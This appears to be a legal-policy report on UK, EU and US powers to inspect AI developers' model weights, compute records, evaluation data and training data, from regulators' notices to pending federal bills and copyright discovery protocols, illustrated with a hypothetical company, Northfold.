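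*Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018) allows the regulator to issue an *assessment notice* ordering a company to let officials into its premises, show them equipment, and help them view and copy information on its computers. Officials can also "observe the processing of personal data that takes place on the premises". If Northfold had a London office, an official could sit next to an engineer and watch what the system retrieved and stored when someone asked it about a named person.

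The regulator can issue an assessment notice without a judge's approval. The company can usually appeal before it has to comply, but in urgent cases the regulator can shorten the wait to seven days. If the regulator reasonably suspects a breach and explains why it can't wait even that long, it can demand immediate entry to business premises. James described these visits as "no-notice inspections without a warrant". The company can ask a court to set aside the claim of urgency, but it has little chance of doing so while officials are waiting to enter. In practice, it is protected by the fact that the notice doesn't authorise force. In the United States, fining a company for refusing such a visit would probably violate *Patel*, the hotel-register ruling, unless the company belonged to a closely regulated industry.

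To search a company's premises, the regulator needs a warrant under *Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 15*. A judge can grant one if there is reasonable suspicion of a breach or if the company disobeyed an assessment notice. Normally, the regulator must first give seven days' notice that it wants access, and the occupier must have unreasonably refused and had a chance to address the judge. The judge can waive the notice, refusal and hearing requirements if the case is urgent or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the search.

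The warrant lets officials "inspect, examine, operate and test" equipment on the premises that the company uses to process personal data. If Northfold's server stood in the London office and handled personal data, officials could test the model on it. They could not use this power to operate a server in Oregon, because it covers only equipment on the premises. But they could require someone in London to copy relevant information that a computer there could display. The government added this provision in 2018 to cover files in the cloud.

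None of these powers mentions model weights, but "information" and "material" are broad enough to include them. The regulator would still have to connect the weights to data protection, for example by suspecting that the model had memorised people's medical details. Data protection authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that the weights of language models do not. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's authorities, concluded that it depends on the model.

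Parliament added to these powers in 2025. An amendment clarified that information notices cover documents. According to the *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), the regulator can also order a company to commission and pay for an expert report, for instance on how an encryption system works. The regulator approves the expert. Such a report might be the best way to examine Northfold's weights, because the expert could work on the company's own machines and give the regulator only the findings.

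Officials conducting an assessment can interview only people who are willing to talk. Since February 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 100* (2025) has let the regulator summon current and former staff when it suspects a breach. The regulator could therefore require an engineer who had left Northfold to explain what the company trained the model on, unless the answer would expose the engineer to prosecution for certain offences.

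### Ofcom's remote viewing

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media companies and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom can demand any information it needs for this work, and can make a company run a test to produce that information.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a company to show officials, remotely and in real time, how its algorithms operate or what a test produces. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* calls this a "Remote Viewing Information Notice". This is a limited form of access order because officials watch the system without controlling it.

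If Ofcom suspected that a video app was recommending self-harm videos to teenagers, it could have the company set up a test account for an imaginary 14-year-old, then watch what the app recommended as someone scrolled. Officials could see the recommendations without the company's help by opening an account themselves. With its help, they could also see the score the algorithm gave each video and whether a safety filter had rejected any.

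Ofcom watches the demonstration in real time, so the company can't alter the results before sending them. The company could still demonstrate a different version of the system from the one customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Ofcom could check for this by comparing the demonstration with results from ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are being used for testing.

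Ofcom's power to view information remotely covers information that demonstrates a system in operation. It does not naturally extend to weights, because a stored file does not show the system running. Ofcom's general power to demand information might cover the file, but Ofcom would have to explain what it could learn about users' safety from the weights that it couldn't learn from a test.

Ofcom has stronger options if it doesn't trust what a company shows it. It can appoint an expert, whom the Act calls a *skilled person*, to write a report, or require the company to appoint one whom Ofcom approves. The company pays in both cases. Officials can also enter British business premises after giving seven days' notice or with a magistrate's warrant.

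These powers don't cover every AI product. In February 2026, while investigating X over sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images on Grok's separate app and website because the Act covers only some chatbots.

### Access to databases and algorithms in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the European Commission powers over very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Northfold sells a model and an assistant, so it would fall outside these powers unless its assistant counted as a search engine of that size.

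The powers to request information under Article 67 and to conduct on-site inspections under Article 69 closely follow EU competition law. Inspectors can copy records and seal rooms, as in a cartel case, but they can also require the company to give them access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain how they work. The company may have to record the explanation, which makes it harder for the company to change its account later.

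The Commission can examine a company's algorithms without visiting the company. Under Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), it can order a company to provide access to "its databases and algorithms", explain them, and retain documents. It can use this power for routine supervision, without suspecting a breach, and can bring in outside experts. Specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission set up in Seville, help it understand such systems.

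A separate article lets it demand data to check compliance. *DSA Recital 96*, part of the law's introductory text, gives the example of data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of algorithms that recommend or moderate content. A platform's test scores and logs would fit that description, so evaluation data is easier to obtain under this law than weights.

The British and European powers compare as follows.

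| Power | Who authorises it | Notice | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK information notice | Information Commission | Usually until the time for an appeal has passed; 24 hours if urgent | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible court order |
| UK assessment notice | Information Commission | As above, but seven days if urgent; none in some cases of suspected breach | Same maximum fine; possible warrant |
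| UK data protection warrant | A judge | Normally seven days; none if urgent or if notice would defeat the search | Forced entry; prosecution for obstruction |
| Ofcom information notice | Ofcom | Ofcom sets the deadline; at least seven days for remote viewing | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; possible prosecution |
| Ofcom entry | Ofcom, or a magistrate if by warrant | Seven days without a warrant | Prosecution for obstruction |
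| EU request (Article 67) | European Commission | The request sets the deadline | For ignoring a binding decision, up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
| EU inspection (Article 69) | European Commission, plus a national judge where national law requires one | None required | Same maximum penalties as for a binding request |
| EU monitoring order (Article 72) | European Commission | The order sets the deadline | Up to 1% of yearly turnover |

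### X's recommender system and Grok

The Commission has used several of these powers on X. In December 2023 it opened an investigation that later covered the platform's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. On 17 January 2025 it asked X to supply internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let other companies' software retrieve data from the platform. Commission staff could use these to check directly how X moderated content and how accounts went viral.

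On the same day, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of 2025. Officials who watch a system run see only the current version, and an order like this makes up for that limitation. Engineers can adjust a recommender system many times a week and change a chatbot's standing instructions in minutes. If nobody keeps the old version, officials may be unable to find out why it behaved as it did.

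British data protection law gives regulators less help with this problem. It is an offence to destroy material that a notice has demanded in order to keep it from the regulator, but a company has a defence if it can prove that it would have deleted the material anyway. If Northfold's servers erased their scheduler logs every 30 days, the company might be able to let the deletions continue. A preservation order also stops routine deletion, but only if the company obeys it.

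In January 2026, after users had generated sexual deepfakes with Grok, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have said publicly whether the order covers old versions of Grok's weights. Without them, investigators could read what engineers wrote about a version that produced illegal images, but could not run that version again to see how easily it produced them.

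On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform. It also extended its older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender system for users' feeds. None of these steps involved entering X's offices, unlike the French criminal search a week later.

The Commission could argue that Article 72 entitles it to examine Grok's weights. Grok can't run without them, so access to the algorithm would mean little if it excluded them. Article 72 is probably better read as letting the Commission study the weights on the company's machines but not take them away, because it provides for "access", whereas Article 69 expressly lets inspectors take copies of records. The EU courts do not seem to have ruled on this.

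X could also reply that the weights belong to xAI, the affiliated company that develops Grok, and so are not among "its" algorithms. That argument is weaker for a recommender system that X runs on its own platform than for a chatbot it obtains from another company. The Commission could send xAI a request under Article 67, which also covers other businesses that may have information about a suspected breach, but it would be requesting information rather than access to a working system.

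## United States demands for records of training compute and model weights, 2023 to 2026

The United States has no statute like the British and European ones that let officials watch a company's algorithm run. The federal government first sought regular information about AI training in 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed to organise industry for the Korean War. It abandoned that attempt within fifteen months. Since then, agencies and states have relied on general investigative powers and on state laws that mostly require companies to publish information. Congress is considering bills that would place auditors or officials inside AI companies.

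### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the President put the government's orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Section 705 also gives the President power to investigate, and a single sentence covers both document demands and on-site inspections. The President may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require anyone to keep records and file reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's books, records, and "premises or property".

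The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has long used this power to send defence suppliers compulsory surveys. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison. The government must keep the information secret if the company asks, unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

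"Information" and "property" are broad enough to include model weights, but the purpose of the inquiry limits what officials can justify taking. If the Commerce Department wanted to know how many large models American companies could train in a year, it would need Northfold's compute records and learn almost nothing from its weights. It would have a better reason to ask for the weights if it were studying whether the model could help an enemy build weapons. Northfold could still offer to let officials test the model on Northfold's servers instead.

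The power to inspect premises has weaker legal support. *Barlow's*, the 1978 ruling that workplace inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses them entry, would be an obstacle if officials used section 705 to enter Northfold's Oregon building without the company's consent. Section 705 is even broader than the workplace-safety law in that case, because it covers "any person" in any line of business. For the same reason, it doesn't fit the exception for closely regulated industries, which also requires a statute to restrict when, where and how officials inspect. The duty to define an inspection's scope in advance helps a little, but the officials who write the definition work for the same government as those who benefit from a broad one.

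Section 705 has another constitutional weakness, because it makes wilfully refusing an inspection a crime without giving the company a chance to object in court first. A company that disobeys a subpoena does get that chance, when the government asks a court to order it to testify or produce documents. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement for inspecting hotel registers. A court would probably respond by requiring administrative warrants, which is how workplace inspections have continued since *Barlow's*. Inspecting property normally means looking at it, so even with a warrant, officials would need a further argument to take the weights away.

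Most of the Act is temporary, and the version Congress passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025. Section 705 lasts two years longer than the Act, so on a plain reading it remains in force until at least September 2027. A company could argue that the section expired with the title that contains it, unless Congress had renewed both.

### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly reports

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general models powerful enough to threaten national security. The companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and digital security protected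 them, and the results of safety tests.

Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that were then standard for training. At full speed, such a cluster would need

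10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to reach the threshold for models. Real training runs more slowly than the theoretical maximum, so a month would be more realistic.

Northfold would therefore have reported its training run, and its cloud provider would have reported the cluster. The government wanted to know who had the weights and how well they guarded them, which a company can explain in a few pages. The order did not require anyone to hand over a copy of the weights.

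The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the department if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days, with seven days for any follow-up. The questions could cover anything relevant to the safety and reliability of the models or to national security. For seven quarters after its first report, the company would have to report any changes or confirm that there were none. The department expected the rules to cover at most 15 companies.

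The proposal still relied on companies to count their own operations. If Northfold had decided that its training run came to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have sent nothing, and the department would have had no reason to ask questions unless the cloud provider's report looked suspicious. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would therefore cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

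10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they can process far more text before crossing it.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never adopted the proposed rules. Critics had argued that a law about production for national defence was a poor basis for supervising the safety of commercial software. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that, under American administrative law, agencies will need new legislation to run a licensing system for AI. Requiring reports is a much smaller step than licensing, and section 705 plainly allows some reporting requirements. The revocation did not change the statute, so a future president could send the same survey again without asking Congress.

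### Model weights under export rules

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the first export rule to treat model weights as controlled technology. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the model was weaker than the best one with published weights. The rule also allowed many transfers to companies from 18 allied countries, including Ireland, without a licence if they met security conditions. The department expected to refuse licences for most other destinations.

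Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it, mainly because of the limits it placed on sales of AI chips. Older rules still require exporters to get permission before sending American technology, including model weights, to embargoed countries or blacklisted companies. But no licence requirement now applies to a model because of how much computing was used to train it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill.

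Anyone who exports items under these controls must still keep the related records, including contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years and let officials inspect and copy them on request. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the Commerce Department issue subpoenas, check how foreign buyers use what they bought, and inspect or seize controlled items that it believes someone is about to export illegally.

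Officials can use these powers to obtain compute records only indirectly. If Northfold's cloud provider had shipped restricted chips to a data centre abroad, officials could ask for the shipping papers and the buyers' names. They could not use the same duty to obtain logs of a training run in Oregon, because Northfold exported nothing when it trained the model. But if an employee had secretly sent the weights to a blacklisted company, the transfer logs and perhaps the file itself would be evidence of an export offence.

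### What federal agencies can demand now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer detailed questions in a "special report" even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited the chatbots' harm to children. The power comes from the same section of the FTC Act that the salt producers challenged in *Morton Salt*. Northfold could therefore rely almost directly on Justice Jackson's answer about the car manufacturers to argue that a power to require reports doesn't let the FTC collect the product.

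The FTC can issue a broader document demand, called a civil investigative demand, when it investigates a possible violation. In July 2023 the press published one in which the FTC asked OpenAI at length how it trained, tested and corrected the models behind ChatGPT. These demands can cover electronic data and "tangible things" as well as documents, so Jackson's answer is less useful against them. The FTC must describe the conduct it is investigating. A company can ask the commission to cancel or narrow the demand, normally within 20 days. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand.

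If the FTC suspected that Northfold had lied to customers about how it tested its model, it could get the evaluation data fairly easily. To get the weights, the FTC would have to overcome the objection that it could buy access to the model like any customer. That objection would be weaker if Northfold had since replaced the model and kept only a stored copy.

Congress can also subpoena records, and it may soon do so more often. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, as Lau and colleagues recount. A congressional committee needs a valid legislative purpose, and the records must be relevant to it. Congress considers itself free to reject trade secret claims, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings. A company would therefore have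 good reason to negotiate before sending a committee its most sensitive files. It might offer to let committee staff read training logs at the company's office.

### State investigations and the laws of California and New York

State attorneys general can issue their own civil investigative demands under consumer protection laws. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general sent demands to Meta and Character.AI over claims that their chatbots offered mental health support. The Fifth Circuit's ruling against immediate access to records still applies, so a state must give the company a chance to object before punishing it.

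California and New York have also passed laws specifically about frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces their approach partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, which California's eventual law does not require.

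California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

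A company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes under SB 53, but it must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't give the state a power to demand that version, but the attorney general could probably get it with a general investigative subpoena, which California law lets heads of state departments issue. The duty to keep records matters because a subpoena is useless if the company has lawfully deleted the records it covers. However, the duty applies only to what the company removed from its published documents. It doesn't require Northfold to keep its scheduler logs, although the compute total in those logs determines whether the law applies to Northfold at all.

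New York's RAISE Act came closer to requiring useful evidence. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after the model was withdrawn. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that made it more like California's law. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*, they narrowed the definition of a large developer to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The main duties begin in January 2027.

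Neither state would necessarily learn of a theft of weights. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the state definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If someone copied Northfold's weights and did nothing with them for a year, Northfold might not have to report the theft during that year, when a warning would be most useful.

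### Four federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of the four bills and covers model weights most directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and provide whatever the programme needed, expressly including code, training data, model weights, and details of the training and architecture. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

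The Department of Energy is a sensible choice if the government must hold weights, because its laboratories already guard nuclear secrets. But the bill lets officials take a copy without first showing that testing on the company's own servers would be inadequate. It also seems to have no special procedure for contesting a request. Northfold would have to sue under general administrative law, or refuse the request and defend itself against a penalty that would grow every day.

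Northfold would probably gain little by claiming that its weights are speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms in a model but not the weights. They draw on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. They acknowledge that the case doesn't bind other courts and that the question remains open.

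The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors instead of government testers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill, which has three sponsors from each party, on 23 July 2026 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and a "very large" developer as one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

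Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The auditor would get access to all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary. The developer could still require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying, removing material or even taking notes. These restrictions would keep the weights safe, but a company could also use a ban on notes to make a careful audit nearly impossible.

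A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out a second check on very large developers. It would judge whether their safety plans were good enough and report at least every six months. For this check, the developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" security measures, and the report would have to describe any serious limits on access. This is a better arrangement because, if a company blocked the examiners, the government should learn of it from the report.

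Officials could ask for the verification organisation's full report and its "supporting materials". They might argue that these materials include the weights if the organisation had tested the model. The more natural reading is that supporting materials are the test results and notes behind the report, so officials would not get the weights as long as the organisation never took a copy. They could get Northfold's evaluation data much more easily, including the questions that belong to outside experts. The bill exempts the materials from public disclosure under freedom-of-information law, but it doesn't give those experts a chance to object.

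The July text gives the government no subpoena power of its own and no right to enter a company's premises. It also doesn't require developers to report their total training compute, even though the 10²⁶ threshold determines who is covered. An auditor could check the total, but only at a company that already accepts that it is a large frontier developer. If Northfold denied this, the Commerce Department would need another way to get its logs, most obviously section 705. The bill improves on state law in one respect by requiring developers to report any theft of frontier model weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

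The original bill would have displaced state rules that require access to models, weights, training data or evaluation results for safety audits. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would instead keep more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original bill, has not formally joined the revised one.

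Two more proposals appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which the newsletter describes as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them.

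| Bill | Who examines the model | Government control over its use |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal (September 2025) | Department of Energy | Release forbidden unless the developer takes part in the testing programme |
| FRONTIER (July 2026 text) | Private auditors, plus licensed verification organisations for the largest developers | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR (December 2026) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
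| SAFE (December 2026 draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards, and a power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE draft would also make compute records more important than they are under the other bills, where they mostly help determine which companies are covered. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Computing is one of the main inputs, so an evaluator checking such a limit would need Northfold's logs for the whole year, including experiments that never led to a product. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

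Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of some AI systems, and compute records would help show which systems the bill covers. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost threshold equals 50 million chip-hours. An agency could check the training cost against the cloud provider's invoices, but a company that owned its chips would have no rental invoices and could dispute which price to apply.

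### Review by the courts

The July version of FRONTIER covers judicial review in unusual detail, but only for emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary would have to show it all the information behind the order and decide within another 30 days. No court could review the facts until the Secretary issued a final order. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real. It could, however, challenge the constitutionality of the law at any time.

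After that, the company could go to a federal court in Washington, which would have to hear the case quickly but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. This is a reasonable compromise for a genuine emergency. Good evidence would matter a great deal, though, and the bill leaves the department dependent on what companies, auditors and members of the public choose or have to report.

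If Northfold refused to show a verification organisation its training logs, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million for each day of refusal. Northfold would get a hearing in that lawsuit, but by then the penalty could have reached tens of millions of dollars. A judge who followed *Patel* might find that such a hearing doesn't give the company a real chance to object before complying. Congress could fix this with a short provision that let a company ask a judge to review a request within a few days and paused the daily penalty in the meantime.

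Court review of MONITOR's licences and SAFE's decisions to block a model would start from ordinary administrative law, which lets courts review most final agency decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval system for AI models even if the First Amendment applied. A company waiting for approval is still in a weak position, because delay hurts it as much as refusal and judges are reluctant to treat a delay as a decision.

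### Amodei's proposals and resident evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

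David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic could certainly afford resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. The criticism is less convincing when a law covers only companies that spend billions on AI, as FRONTIER's strictest duties do, because Anthropic would be among the first companies to have evaluators in its offices. Schiff, who has no AI company to protect, had already called for monitors in September. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) described "truly independent monitors" inside the companies as one of the most promising suggestions.

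An evaluator who works at Northfold every day could see things an occasional visitor would miss. They could watch the scheduler during a training run, ask an engineer why a job had restarted, and notice if the company tested one version of a model and used another. The weights would never have to leave the building. The main risk is that evaluators might come to depend on the people they work beside, a familiar problem with bank examiners. The government could rotate evaluators between companies, which bank supervisors have also tried.

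Resident inspectors are harder to justify constitutionally than auditors who visit by appointment, because an administrative warrant normally authorises a particular inspection, not a presence lasting years. Nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at power plants, and meat inspectors work inside slaughterhouses, but those businesses need government permission to operate and, unlike AI developers, have accepted close supervision for decades.

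A law like SAFE or MONITOR could supply some of the missing regulation. Once developers had to meet federal safety standards or obtain approval for each model, the government could argue that AI development was a closely regulated industry, which *Burger* allows officials to inspect without a warrant. The government would have a strong safety interest and a good explanation of why occasional warrants were not enough. *Burger* also requires the statute to limit officials' discretion, and a hastily written law would be most likely to fail that requirement. An evaluator entitled to see "everything" at any time would be less constrained than the inspectors of Joseph Burger's junkyard, who could come only during business hours and look only at records, vehicles and parts.

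Hiring private evaluators wouldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results. The Court upheld the tests on safety grounds, without requiring warrants. FRONTIER would go further by compelling the assessments and sending the reports to the Commerce Department, though a court might well still accept the assessments as reasonable.

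Northfold could also claim that a permanent evaluator took part of its property without compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A permanent evaluator would be on site much more often. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government could generally still carry out ordinary health and safety inspections, and could still require access in return for a permit if the access was related and proportionate to the risk. Access to test models for dangerous abilities would probably meet that condition, but probably not if the evaluator also looked through Northfold's pricing plans.

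Companies can avoid these questions by consenting. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor Northfold invites needs no warrant, but Northfold can decide what to show and ask the auditor to leave.

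## Training data, chat logs and weights in lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

Some of the most detailed American rules for examining an AI company's files come from copyright lawsuits. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other newspapers and many authors have brought similar cases, most of which are now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

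Before an American civil trial, each side can make the other hand over evidence, but only evidence that bears on the case. This process is called discovery, and a government agency that has sued a company can use it too.

### Documents, premises and proportionality

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats files and premises separately, much as the law on agency subpoenas does. Under Rule 34(a)(1), which e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34* reproduces, a party can "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, stored data and physical objects that its opponent controls. Rule 34(a)(2) lets the party enter the opponent's land or other property to inspect, photograph or test what is there, including any "operation on it". The party doesn't need a warrant, because the opponent gets a written request, normally has 30 days to respond, and can object. If the opponent objects, the requesting party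 must persuade a judge to order the inspection.

Rule 34(a)(1) fits model weights better than most investigative statutes do, because it covers "data compilations" in any medium and does not require them to be records of anything. Because the rule also includes the word "test", a litigant can argue for running the model, which permission to seize a file may not include. But when the rule's drafters added testing and sampling in 2006, they warned that they were not creating a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems. Someone suing Northfold would probably have to explain why querying the model through an API was not enough.

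Rule 26 limits these demands to evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence, and requires each request to be proportionate, given what is at stake, which side has the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that plaintiffs need to show that looking at a dataset is worthwhile, but don't have to prove first that it contains their books. In Encyclopaedia Britannica's case against the AI search company Perplexity, the judge made Perplexity host six more months of data for inspection instead of the ten that Britannica wanted, according to ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now*.

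Rule 26 also lets a judge issue a protective order, which can require that trade secrets be disclosed only in a specified way. The parties usually negotiate the terms and ask the judge to approve them.

### Training data on a secured computer

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, too much text to print or read. Lawyers therefore adapted their existing procedures for inspecting source code, as Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* explains. OpenAI introduced one of the first protocols for training data in September 2024, in the California case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*.

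The New York judge approved a similar protocol in October 2024, the *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024). OpenAI keeps the data on its own computer, and the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts search it from a laptop in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office or another location OpenAI chooses. The plaintiffs must name each reviewer five business days before that person's first visit. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification, and sign in and out. They cannot bring phones, cameras or drives into the room, except to copy their notes at the end of the day while OpenAI supervises.

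Reviewers can run automated searches day and night and ask OpenAI to install the reviewers' own software. Their notes may include statistics, such as the number of matches, but no training data. If they want an extract, they save it in a special folder, and OpenAI has seven business days to supply it or object. A judge settles disputes the two sides can't resolve. OpenAI may watch the reviewers from outside the room, but only to check that they don't copy anything. Microsoft accepted nearly identical terms in the court's *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for data it had used to adjust OpenAI's models after their main training.

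Working on the company's machines can be slow, and results can be lost. The *Tremblay* plaintiffs cancelled a search for a single work of theirs because it would have taken more than six hours. In November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased search results that the Times's experts had stored on a machine OpenAI had provided. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names that made it useful. The Times's lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the plaintiffs had requested.

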